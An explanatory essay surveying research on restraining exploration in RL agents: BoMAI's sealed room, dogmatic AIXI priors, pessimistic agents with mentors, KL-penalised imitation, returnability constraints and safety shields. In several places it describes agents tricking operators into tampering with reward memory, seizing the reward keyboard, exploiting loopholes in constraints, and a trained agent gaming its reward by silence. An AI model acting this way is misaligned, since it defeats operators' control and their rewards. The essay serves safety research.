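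BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of exchanges and a time limit. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining exchange gets a reward of 0. The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. Cohen and colleagues think a large company could afford it.

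BoMAI chooses its actions only to raise the reward for the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that reward, so it would gain nothing by taking over a bank or a country.

By the same reasoning, BoMAI gains nothing from learning how to do such things. Suppose it could find out whether a certain message, carried out of the room by the operator, would give it control of a power station. The answer wouldn't change the best actions for the rest of the episode, so the information has a value of 0. Lengthening the episode doesn't change this as long as the door stays shut. On the button machine, by contrast, one extra press was enough to make the agent run the test again.

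BoMAI still has reasons to learn about the outside world. If the operator asks about cancer, knowing more about it helps BoMAI give an answer that earns reward. It also has reasons to study the operator. In an episode of 20 exchanges, it might use the first to learn what sort of arguments the operator likes, then make such arguments in the other 19. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent will aim for convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They regard this as a fault that people can fix by trial and error, since a bad answer has no effect until someone acts on it.

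BoMAI is restrained both by its horizon and by planning as if its single most probable model of the world were true. On the button machine that model would be "the button is a dud", with probability 0.9, so the agent would expect no benefit from testing the button at any horizon. It can still investigate things that its most probable model treats as random, such as the operator's mood. For deliberate exploration, it hands whole episodes to a human mentor.

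Cutting the horizon limits what an agent can do on long tasks. BoMAI can't order a laboratory experiment, wait for the result and collect reward for using it, because the result arrives in a later episode. It can recommend the experiment if the operator, like MONA's overseer, immediately rewards proposals that look promising, and Cohen and colleagues mention research agendas as something an operator might ask for. People would then carry out the experiment, and the agent's incentive would be to make it sound worthwhile.

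### What the proof needs

All of this assumes that BoMAI has an accurate model of its situation, but it has to learn that model from experience, which may not be enough. The computer stores each reward in its memory, and a clever agent might form two theories about which reward counts, the one the operator typed or the one the memory holds later. If the second theory were true, the agent could get more reward by tricking the operator into going out and starting something that would eventually alter the memory. As long as nobody has ever tampered with the computer, both theories fit the evidence equally well.

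Cohen and colleagues therefore build a preference for the harmless theories into the prior. They represent each theory as a simple program that predicts observations and rewards, and they multiply its prior probability by a factor β, between 0 and 1, for every bit of memory it uses during an episode. Memory used between episodes carries no penalty. A harmless theory can leave the outside world frozen while the door is shut and compute what happened there afterwards. A theory in which rewards depend on outside tampering has to compute the tampering before it can predict the rewards, so it should need more memory during the episode.

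That last step is an assumption, and the proof depends on it. The proof also needs three other conditions:

- The true description of the world must be among the theories that BoMAI considers. This is what makes it impossible to run, since it would have to simulate the whole world many times over.
- Nobody must have tampered with the computer.
- β must be small enough.

Under these assumptions, the theorem shows that the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless theories approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

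The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that successful programs for ten standard control problems generally used wider neural networks when the problems were larger. But the two largest problems were the same size by their measure, while the networks used for them were 400 and 1,600 units wide. Most of these programs also choose actions without modelling the world in the way BoMAI does. Cohen and colleagues present the comparison only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

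The theorem allows BoMAI to hold dangerous theories at first, for any finite number of episodes. For that period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, which the mentor can demonstrate repeatedly. BoMAI never sees the outside world directly, so they expect it to learn this well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but the proof doesn't cover the order in which an agent learns things.

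A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online post about BoMAI, objected that safety in the limit should not be judged without also judging usefulness in the limit. If the agent became safe only by becoming hopelessly inefficient, we would learn little about agents that people might build. The reply was that the principle is right but BoMAI's safety does not depend on any such loss. However, a smaller β, which strengthens the memory penalty, lowers the prior of every theory that uses much memory, including the true one, so BoMAI may need more evidence to find it.

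Checking is even harder, because an inspector can test the locks and time the episodes but can't see inside BoMAI's model of the world. A harmless theory and a dangerous one predict the same rewards until somebody tampers with the memory.

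## Confident and pessimistic beliefs

With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner on the button machine stops testing once it gives the untested button less than about a 9% chance of being good. With a discount factor of 0.99, the figure drops to about 1%. A designer who can set the agent's beliefs can therefore stop the test without changing its reward, its horizon or its buttons, but a patient agent needs a far more confident belief than an impatient one. (The figures for the machine in this section are again calculations for illustration.)

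### How sure the agent has to be

The thresholds come from rearranging Tannira and Bettencourt's index formula. When the safe button gives 0.5, the agent tests the other button only if it thinks the chance that the button is good is above (1 − γ)/(2 − γ). For a patient agent this threshold is close to 1 − γ, so if γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the estimated chance has to be about ten times lower before the agent leaves the button alone. For an agent that doesn't discount and has N presses left, the threshold is 1/(N + 1), or 4.8% with 20 presses.

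An agent also has to be more pessimistic to skip the test when the possible reward is larger. At γ = 0.9, a button with a 0.6% chance of being good is worth testing if a good button gives a reward of 10, and a 0.06% chance is enough if it gives 100. A sufficiently pessimistic belief will always stop the test, whereas lowering the discount factor may not. To choose that belief, the designer has to know roughly how large the reward could be.

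A low estimate is also easy to overturn. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the button is good. A clue that is three times as likely to appear if the button is good raises this to about 1.5%, which is enough for the agent to test it. An estimate of exactly zero would never rise, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability. But an agent with that estimate could not explain a visitor who pressed the button and got paid.

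Believing that exploration could be disastrous restrains a patient agent more than doubting that it will help. Suppose the agent assigns some probability to a world in which pressing the untested button even once permanently ends all reward from both buttons. If it is not in that world, it still believes the button has a 10% chance of being good.

| γ | With no fear of ruin, the agent stops testing if the chance of a good button is below | With the usual 10% chance, it stops testing if the chance of ruin is above |
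|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.99% | 8.3% |
| 0.999 | 0.10% | 9.0% |

The figure in the last column never passes 9.1%, however patient the agent becomes. A more patient agent cares more about both the many presses on which it could use a good button and the many presses it would lose.

### A belief that never meets a test

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that confident, pessimistic beliefs can hold an ideal planner to almost any behaviour. The planner is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could generate. A common version of its prior halves a world's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that generates it. AIXI updates on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run it, but theorists use it as a model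 of a perfect Bayesian agent. Because a program's length depends on the programming language, the definition leaves the prior partly open, and Leike and Hutter chose a prior that produces this result.

Take any policy π that a computer could follow, such as "always press the safe button", and an ordinary AIXI prior. Write ξ for the predictions that this prior makes when it averages over all its worlds. Leike and Hutter add one more world, ν. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν produces the same observations and rewards as ξ. After the first departure from π, ν pays a reward of 0 for ever, which they call hell. They then mix the two:

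ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. They call the result a dogmatic prior. The agent gives ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε), so with ε = 0.01 it is about 99% sure that any departure leads to hell.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict everything it sees equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. After a million steps the agent is still 99% sure of hell. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Leike and Hutter scale values to the same range, so a steady reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5. Departing from π is then worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or 0.0099, even if the agent would receive a reward of 1 forever afterwards in the ordinary worlds. Following π has the same value as under the ordinary prior. If that value is more than ε, π's action is the only optimal one.

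On the button machine, the safe button is worth 0.5, so an agent that puts the chance of hell above one half won't test the other button, even if it is otherwise certain that the button is good. Watching a visitor press the untested button and get a reward doesn't change this, because only the agent's own departures lead to hell.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend the problem to agents that predict their own actions along with the rest of the world. Like Leike and Hutter, they see confident, pessimistic beliefs as a fault to fix, and they regard doing so safely as an open challenge. A designer who wants less exploration might instead instill such beliefs on purpose.

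### Where the dogma gives way

The restraint ends when the agent has little to lose. If the safe button breaks and gives no reward, following π is worth less than ε, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid the untested button. So the agent may start experimenting when something has already gone wrong. A smaller ε postpones this but cannot rule it out, since an agent that expects no reward anyway loses nothing by ending up in hell.

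A short horizon can have the same effect. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly. With a dogmatic prior and a long horizon, AIXI follows that policy and does worse than an agent that guesses at random. With a horizon of one step, it learns to predict the sequence. When the policy is about to make a mistake, the agent expects no reward for following it, and it ignores later rewards, so it expects to lose nothing by deviating. A designer who added a short horizon to a dogmatic prior as an extra precaution might therefore weaken the restraint.

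The belief also has to survive the agent's own accidents. If the agent takes an unintended action even once and then receives any reward, this proves that ν is false and leaves the agent with its ordinary prior and its ordinary reasons to explore. Deliberate exploration can have the same effect. BayesExp, developed by Tor Lattimore, explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough, and Leike and Hutter present such an extra exploration component as a remedy for bad priors.

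Thompson sampling is another way to escape a dogmatic belief. With ε = 0.01, a Thompson sampler acts as if the world were ordinary in about one of every hundred draws. The doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that the average performance of such an agent converges to the best possible from wherever it has ended up. If trained networks do something like Thompson sampling, as Rentschler and Roberts suspect, they would not stay stuck in a dogmatic belief for long.

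Finally, the worlds the agent considers must include some with a hell, a state of permanent ruin that it cannot escape. Leike and Hutter note that agents eventually do as well as possible if they consider only worlds in which they can always get back to any earlier situation, and if they look further and further ahead as they age. Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can always get back, so a designer could not use the threat of permanent ruin to deter an agent built on that assumption from exploring.

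### What a false certainty costs

Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, some dogmatic prior makes AIXI collect within ε of the reward that policy would collect, in any environment. This is less useful to a cautious designer than it sounds, because the designer could run the policy directly. A planner that follows the policy only because it expects deviating to go badly adds nothing of its own until the reward it expects from following the policy becomes very low.

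The theorem works just as well for installing bad behaviour. An agent with the wrong dogma can get stuck on any bandit arm that gives some reward, or repeat the same loop for ever. A careless or hostile designer could also make the agent believe it will end up in hell unless it presses the untested button.

The agent gives few outward signs of its mistake. Whatever its prior, AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy accurately, because it keeps seeing those results. An inspector who compared its predictions with what happened would find them excellent, and would have to ask about the action it never takes to discover the mistake. If the untested button is good, the agent earns half of what it could for as long as it runs, and it never observes anything that shows this.

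Attaching the pessimistic belief to one action would leave more of the agent's planning intact. A designer could make the agent believe that the world is ordinary until somebody presses the untested button and gives no reward afterwards. The agent could then plan freely while avoiding the button. It would also have a reason to keep visitors away from the button, since it would believe a visitor's press to be just as ruinous. If it believed that only its own press would end the rewards, it would no longer have this reason, but it would still give bad advice to anyone who asked whether pressing was safe.

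### Stopping on the evidence

An agent can also stop exploring without holding any false belief. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives a step-by-step example.

The agent can take a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky one. The risky action either gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the risky action giving 0 forever, and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to the rewards of 1 starting at step i, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1 and less for each later step. The discount factor is 0.9, and the values below are on the same scale as in the dogmatic theorem.

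At step 0, the agent can try the risky action once and go back if it fails. With probability 0.25 the action already works, and the agent earns 1 per step from then on. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and then earns 0.5 per step, which has a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of trying is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying, so the first try is worthwhile.

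Suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The possibility that the action never works now has a probability of 102/103, and all the later starting steps together have only 1/103. Another try, at any later step, is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent never tries again. By the same reasoning, a failure at step 9 would already have been enough.

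If the risky action starts to work at step 200, an agent that has stopped trying it will never find out. Cohen, Catt and Hutter still think stopping seems reasonable, because they prove that agents which keep trying everything end up destroyed or incapacitated.

The agent stops exploring for good because its prior makes it very unlikely that a dud button will start working later. If it instead gave a dud a steady 1% chance per step of starting to work, the probability it assigned to the button working would approach 100% while it used the safe action, and it would eventually try the button again. So a designer who relies on an agent having finished exploring is relying on its beliefs about how the world changes, as well as its beliefs about the button.

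### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that avoids new things because it is unsure about them. It starts with a prior over possible worlds and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step it collects worlds, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It scores every plan by its worst result in any of these worlds and follows the plan with the best score. The designer sets β, and a higher β includes more worlds and makes the agent more pessimistic.

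In an earlier version of the button machine, the untested button was good with probability 0.1, a dud with probability 0.85 and a cause of permanent jamming with probability 0.05. With β = 0.9, the agent keeps the dud world and the good world, whose probabilities add up to 0.95. In the dud world a test loses half a point and gains nothing, so the agent stays with the safe button at every discount factor and with any number of presses left. It would do the same if a good button gave 100 points, because the prize doesn't affect the worst case.

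The same rule makes the agent turn down good bets. If the button were good with probability 0.85 and otherwise a dud, pressing it would yield more on average than pressing the safe button, even on the last press. The agent would still refuse to press it.

A pessimistic agent also ignores the worlds it has not kept, so if β is too low, it can be more reckless than a planner that weighs every world. Suppose a safe button gives a reward of 0.95, and an untested one gives 1 with probability 0.92 and permanently jams the machine with probability 0.08. An ordinary planner expects 0.92 per press from the untested button, so it doesn't press it. A pessimist with β = 0.9 keeps only the world where the button works, so it does. With β = 0.95, it also keeps the world where the machine jams, and it leaves the button alone.

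### When the pessimist asks

An agent that avoided everything new would never improve, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. To decide whether to hand over control, the agent randomly draws one world and one guess about the mentor's policy from its beliefs, then calculates how well that policy would do in that world. If that score beats the agent's own worst-case score by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over if every plan has a worst-case score of 0.

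On the button machine, the agent's own score is 0.5. Suppose it assigns a 50% chance that the mentor would press the untested button now and keep using it if it was good. Then one draw in twenty combines such a mentor with a good button, for a value of 1. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, one of the distributions that Cohen and Hutter suggest, it is below 0.5 a quarter of the time. The agent therefore hands control to the mentor about once in 80 presses. If the mentor tries the button and it is good, the agent learns this and uses it from then on. If the mentor keeps choosing the safe button, the agent learns to expect that and hands over control less often.

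Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and the probability that it asks the mentor for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

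Their main safety result concerns any event E that has never happened. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own choice is at most

(1 − β)/(c × w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true world. The proof uses a second world that is identical to the true one until E happens and gives no reward afterwards, and c is the prior probability of that second world divided by w. Until E happens, both worlds fit the evidence equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at c. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the second world under consideration. Any plan that would cause E then has a worst-case score of 0, so the agent either finds a better plan or asks the mentor.

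The designers only need to trust the mentor not to cause E. They don't need to be able to define E or even think of it. The agent pressing an untested button is such an event until somebody presses it, so the result applies directly to new experiments.

The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. Suppose a long period of learning from the mentor has raised w to 0.9, and c is 0.001 because describing E takes about ten extra bits. To keep the risk below 1%, β has to be above 0.99999. With β that high, the agent also keeps considering imaginary worlds where all sorts of harmless novelties lead to punishment, so it leaves those to the mentor too. The theorem covers only unprecedented events, so once the mentor has caused an event, such as by trying an experiment on one willing person, it gives no protection against the agent repeating it.

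Cohen and Hutter also describe a case of instrumental exploration that could be dangerous. An agent may be unsure whether its reward tracks its operators' satisfaction or the number typed into a particular keyboard. A Bayesian agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out, since it could then adjust its strategy. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps both theories but judges the takeover by the first, under which the takeover earns little reward because it leaves the operators dissatisfied, so it doesn't take over the keyboard. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and want it made more rigorous before anyone relies on it.

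### Two ways to use an imaginary hell

The dogmatic agent and the pessimist both avoid the untested button because they consider a possible world that gives no reward after the button is pressed. Neither has pressed it, so neither has seen evidence that would make this world less probable. The dogmatic agent assigns nearly all its probability to one such world and averages over possible worlds in the usual way. The pessimist may assign each such world only a tiny probability, but it judges actions by their worst case.

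The difference between the dogmatic agent and the pessimist matters most when the safe button breaks. The dogmatic agent then expects its policy to earn nothing, so it may start to experiment. The pessimist finds that every plan has a worst-case score of 0 and calls its mentor. It can also learn from what the mentor does, while the dogmatic agent discounts any success that isn't its own. The pessimist doesn't need to hold a false belief about the world, so its averaged beliefs can still be accurate when someone asks for them.

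The dogmatic prior's one advantage in theory is that its restraint holds in any environment. Cohen and Hutter's theorems, like the one about BoMAI, require the true world to be among those the agent considers, an assumption that *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls realizability. A real agent is too small to meet this assumption, and nobody has shown how much of the pessimistic agent's guarantee would hold without it.

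Cohen and Hutter don't offer a practical algorithm. Their agent is tractable only when it considers a very simple set of worlds, and they hope approximations will keep its virtues. They mention that Gaskett found in 2003 that planning for the absolute worst case did more harm than good. Their agent is less pessimistic than that, because β lets it ignore the least likely worlds.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

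Developers of language models already use a method that resembles this caution. They train a model to imitate human text, then train it further with rewards while penalising it for drifting too far from the imitation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examined whether such a penalty would restrain a very capable agent. They measured drift by KL divergence, which is roughly how much evidence an observer would expect to gather that the agent chose the actions rather than the imitation.

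An ideal Bayesian imitator can't rule out that the people it imitates would behave quite differently after an unprecedented event. For every theory of how these people act, there is another that makes the same predictions until the event, but then predicts that they will pursue reward single-mindedly. Both theories fit the record equally well, so the imitator must keep some belief in the second. An agent can wait for such an event and then follow the second theory, and its total penalty has a limit that doesn't depend on how much human behaviour the imitator has studied. The worlds that protect a pessimistic agent have the same structure, but that agent avoids the uncertainty, whereas this one can exploit it.

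More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues proved that this number falls extremely slowly. In an unfamiliar setting, a trusted person's habit of never running a certain test would therefore do little to restrain an agent that wants to experiment.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on a real network. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model, played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played the teacher. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It had a fixed budget for drifting from the original model, either 10 or 20 units per conversation. With 20 units, it learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. With 10 units, it did this some of the time. A budget of 10 allows behaviour that the original model would produce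 about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers ignore their students even that often. Another language model judged the original teacher better than the trained ones in 85% to 89% of comparisons.

The agents' silence was hardly an experiment, and they were too weak to carry out the strategy in the theorem. But the result shows that a trained agent can use up its whole allowance on one simple habit that its model of people did not rule out. Most of the drift came at the start of a conversation, and staying silent afterwards added very little.

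Cohen and colleagues would replace the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps several plausible models of the trusted mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models put the chance that the mentor would press the untested button at 0.2, 0.05 and 0, and the chance of pressing the safe button at 0.8, 0.95 and 1. The imitator uses 0 for the untested button, which forbids pressing it, and 0.8 for the safe one. It asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the true model of the mentor is among those it keeps, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the mentor.

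This method has no practical version either. One possible approximation is to train several networks and treat their disagreements as uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the plausible models. A mistake that every network makes would not show up as disagreement.

### Setting the beliefs of a trained network

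In a planner like AIXI, the designer writes the prior down explicitly, and an inspector can read it. A trained network contains no list of possible worlds with their probabilities, and none of this work shows how to give a network a chosen belief and keep it there. Even the Mixtral experiment left the model's beliefs unchanged and only limited how far the agent could drift from them.

Training would probably damage a dogmatic belief. The belief lasts in an ideal planner because the planner never departs from its policy, but learning algorithms usually try some actions at random. An agent that presses the forbidden button by accident during training and receives an ordinary reward learns that pressing it does not lead to hell. The designer could remove the button from training or add a penalty for pressing it. If the designer adds a penalty, the agent learns about a real penalty and might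 later discover that it no longer applies.

Setting the right belief might not be enough either. Zintgraf and colleagues' simulated robot had accurate beliefs but never learned to act on them without a curiosity reward. A network could likewise output that pressing a button would be ruinous and still press it, if its actions depend on habits that the statement doesn't affect.

An agent's behaviour gives an inspector only limited help. An agent that avoids the button because it expects a dud will press it for a small bonus: anything above 0.225, with γ = 0.9 and a 5% estimate. An agent that sees a 50% chance of ruin, and otherwise the usual 10% chance of a good button, wants almost 2.5, about half of everything it expects to earn. In principle, an inspector could raise the offer until the agent accepts, to measure its reluctance. With a real hazard, the inspector would have to get the agent's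 answer without letting it press the button. A pessimist would need a different check, because β determines how much of its belief the agent takes into account, but not whether the dangerous world is included.

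## Constraining which experiments are allowed

A designer can forbid experiments that carry too much risk without changing the agent's goals, patience or beliefs. The agent then plans as before, but only among the remaining actions. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids untested actions because they score badly in the worst world it considers plausible. A constraint instead rules out any action whose risk is over the limit, however well it scores.

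The designer still has to say what counts as a risk. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed that an explorer should always be able to get back to where it started. Most exploration algorithms instead assumed ergodicity, meaning that the agent can always get back. People seem to make sure they can get back without being told to. A novice raises a model helicopter slightly off the ground and puts it down again, and a skier avoids a valley with no lift.

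### A way home

Moldovan and Abbeel imagine that the operators recall the agent at some unknown time T. A plan for exploring is safe at level δ if a single return policy, π_r, would then bring the agent home with at least that probability:

E[Pr(π_r leads from S_T back to s₀)] ≥ δ.

Here s₀ is home and S_T is where the agent is when the recall comes. The average is over chance events and all the ways the agent believes the world might be. Among the plans that meet this condition, the agent picks the one with the highest expected reward plus exploration bonus, which is a curiosity reward. This is a constrained optimisation.

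Simpler conditions fail. A list of safe places and actions doesn't work, because the same action can be part of a safe plan and of a plan that repeats it until something breaks. Requiring that a way back exist in every possible world isn't enough either, because the agent may not know which way back works in the world it is in. Averaging the possible worlds into one is also misleading, because a door that may be permanently locked becomes a door that opens half the time, and the agent expects to get out by pushing repeatedly.

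Checking the exact condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. The proof starts from the standard logic puzzle of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Moldovan and Abbeel built a world in which the way home passes through one stage per clause. Each stage has three exits, and an exit opens only if its variable has the right value. The agent considers every combination of values equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home only if the puzzle has a solution.

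They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check. The agent plans in the averaged world after all, but each step carries a deduction for uncertainty:

σ = Σ E[min(0, P − E[P])],

where P is the unknown probability of each possible result of the step. For a move that either always works or never does, and that the agent thinks works with probability 0.8, the deduction is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The agent first finds the best return policy and its score from every place, and then the best exploring plan that keeps the overall score above δ. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that this score never exceeds the true chance of getting home. The agent may therefore reject safe plans, but it never accepts a plan that is unsafe by its own beliefs. In their first set of experiments, the deduction was about twice as large as it needed to be.

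In those experiments the agent explored a grid of squares at different heights. It could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. Unconstrained explorers dropped into pits and got stuck, so the constrained ones uncovered more of the map on random grids. A second experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table gives the drop in the entropy of the rover's height map, so a larger number means the rover learned more.

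| Required chance of getting back | What the rover learned |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Safe exploration was impossible with a requirement of 1.0. Planning took 1.6 seconds per step without the constraint and 4.6 to 10.9 seconds with it.

Requiring returnability limits where an agent explores but can increase how much it explores, which is awkward for a designer who wants less exploration. The constraint ruled out moves that could have ended the expedition, and the rover learned between two and eleven times as much as it did without the constraint.

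### A limit and a price

On the button machine, suppose the first press of the untested button pays out as usual and then, with probability 0.02, jams the machine for good. If the machine survives, later presses carry no risk. The button is still good with probability 0.1, and the agent has 1,000 presses left. (The figures for the machine in this section are again calculations for illustration.)

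An agent that never tests collects 500. An agent that tests averages 0.1 on the first press and, if the machine doesn't jam, 0.55 on each of the other 999. Its expected total is 0.1 + 0.98 × 999 × 0.55, or about 538.6. The planner therefore tests, and would do so for any risk of a jam up to about 9%.

The designer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a jam happens, or forbid any press with more than a 0.01 risk of a jam.

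| Payoff of a good button | Expected total with a test | Penalty needed to prevent the test | Does a limit of 0.01 prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 538.6 | 1,928 | Yes |
| 2 | 636.6 | 6,828 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,420.6 | 46,029 | Yes |

To set the penalty, the discount factor or the horizon, the designer needs to know how large the prize could be. The limit forbids the press regardless of the prize. But at a risk of 0.009, the limit has no effect, and the agent presses for any expected gain, however small.

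The limit also depends on the agent's estimate of the risk. If the agent puts the risk at 0.005 when it is really 0.02, the limit doesn't stop it from testing the button, which it does expecting a total of 546.8. A penalty of 2,500 can fail in the same way, because it prevents the test if the agent knows the true risk but not if the agent believes the risk is 0.005.

How the designer words the limit also matters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes the common approach of setting a budget for the expected total risk, and warns that this doesn't guarantee the safety of any single run. If the budget on the button machine is 0.01 jams on average, the agent can toss a fair coin and test the button on heads. It then expects 519.3 and stays within budget, even though the press it makes on heads carries twice the permitted risk. Moldovan and Abbeel's optimisation also usually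 produces randomised plans. These sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly, so Moldovan and Abbeel had it take the safest of the actions that the plan proposed.

A limit on each press closes this loophole but lets small risks add up. An agent could press ten untested buttons, each with a 0.9% risk of jamming the machine, for a combined risk of 8.6%. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent replans after every step and treats its current position as the new home, so a level of 0.98 likewise applies to each plan, not to the whole expedition.

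### Testing only the edge

Another family of methods starts with experiments known to be safe and uses their results to find others that are safe. Suppose the machine had a dial instead of two buttons, and the strain on the machine changed only gradually from one setting to the next. Readings at setting 3 could then show that setting 4 was safe. These methods don't help with the two buttons, because pressing one reveals nothing about the other.

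*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) describes using SafeOpt to tune a drone's controller. At each trial, SafeOpt considers only settings that its model already predicts to be safe. From these it picks out the settings that might beat the best one so far and those that might show further settings to be safe, then tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety limits at once and proves that the set of settings predicted to be safe keeps growing for as long as growth is possible.

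A drone's controller can jump from one setting to any other, but a rover has to drive there and back. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, adapted the idea to agents that move. Each cell of their grid has an unknown safety score, and a cell is unsafe if its score is below a threshold h. The agent estimates the score of a cell by averaging noisy readings from nearby and works out how far off the average might be. It then certifies a new cell s if some certified cell s′ satisfies

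l(s′) − L × (distance from s′ to s) ≥ h.

Here l(s′) is the lowest plausible score of the certified cell, and L is the most the score can change per unit of distance. In the experiments L was 0.08, so a certified cell whose score is at least 0.2 above the threshold can be used to certify cells up to 2.5 units away. The agent must also be able to reach the new cell from the certified area and return.

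The agent explores by driving to whichever certified cell on the edge has the most uncertain score. Once the scores throughout the certified area are certain enough, it stops exploring to learn which cells are safe and collects reward inside that area. Murali and colleagues proved that, with a probability the designer chooses (they chose 95%), the agent never enters an unsafe cell.

The proof depends on information that the agent can't learn by exploring safely. Someone must supply a safe starting area, the correct result of each move, and a value for L. The noise in the readings must also meet the proof's conditions. If the agent used 0.08 for L but the true value were 0.16, the reading in the example would show only that cells up to 1.25 units away are safe, and the agent would certify some cells without good grounds.

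Murali and colleagues tested the method on data from the Mars crater region that Moldovan and Abbeel had used. About a sixth of the cells were too steep to be safe. Their agent entered none of these, while an agent using an earlier method of the same kind entered one. Their agent also certified nearly three times as many cells and earned a mean reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567. The reported cell counts are 1,979 and 674, but a 40 by 40 grid has only 1,600 cells, so the ratio may be more reliable than the counts. The new method runs much faster but needs more readings because it expands more cautiously.

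*BOATS* (2024), which applies SafeOpt to unstable combustion, points out that the method may never reach safe settings that are cut off from the starting area by unsafe ones. A designer might welcome this, since experiments unlike anything known to be safe stay off limits permanently. But the method encourages exploration inside the area certified as safe. Murali and colleagues' agent measures safety there before it pursues reward, and it takes even the measurements that a planner would skip because they don't help it earn reward.

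### Shields and what they cost

A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks those that are too risky. It has to look ahead because, as *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) notes, a learner can't stay safe merely by stopping just before it enters an unsafe state. For example, a car speeding toward a wall will crash if it starts braking too late.

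*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that learns the risks while the agent learns the task. For each action, the shield estimates the chance of an accident within the next 100 steps, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It blocks the action if that chance is above 5%. If every action is above 5%, it allows those whose estimated risk is closest to that of the safest action.

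They tested the finished policies in simulation, repeating each experiment 100 times. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. Without a shield, it earned a reward of 9.57 and had an accident in 40.1% of episodes. With the shield, it earned 5.12 and had no accidents. In another task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can drag it in. Without a shield, it earned 30.35 and had accidents in 99.2% of episodes. With one, it earned 8.27 and had accidents in 3.9%. When the shield was given the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 and had accidents in 4.5%. So on this task, roughly half of the lost reward came from avoiding danger, and the rest came from not knowing the true probabilities.

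How far a shield looks ahead can matter as much as an agent's own horizon. On the two roads, a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer prevented no accidents, and the accident rate stayed at 40.1%. With a look-ahead of 100 steps, the rate fell to zero.

Learning what is safe also takes data, and a cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting it. Brorholt and colleagues point out that such a shield treats untried actions the same as actions known to be risky, so they let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it acted at random. In a task about avoiding other aircraft, shields that treated untested actions as safe until shown otherwise led to safer policies than cautious shields did. With a cautious shield, the agent found an imperfect route early on, and the shield rated that route safer than the alternatives because the agent had more data on it.

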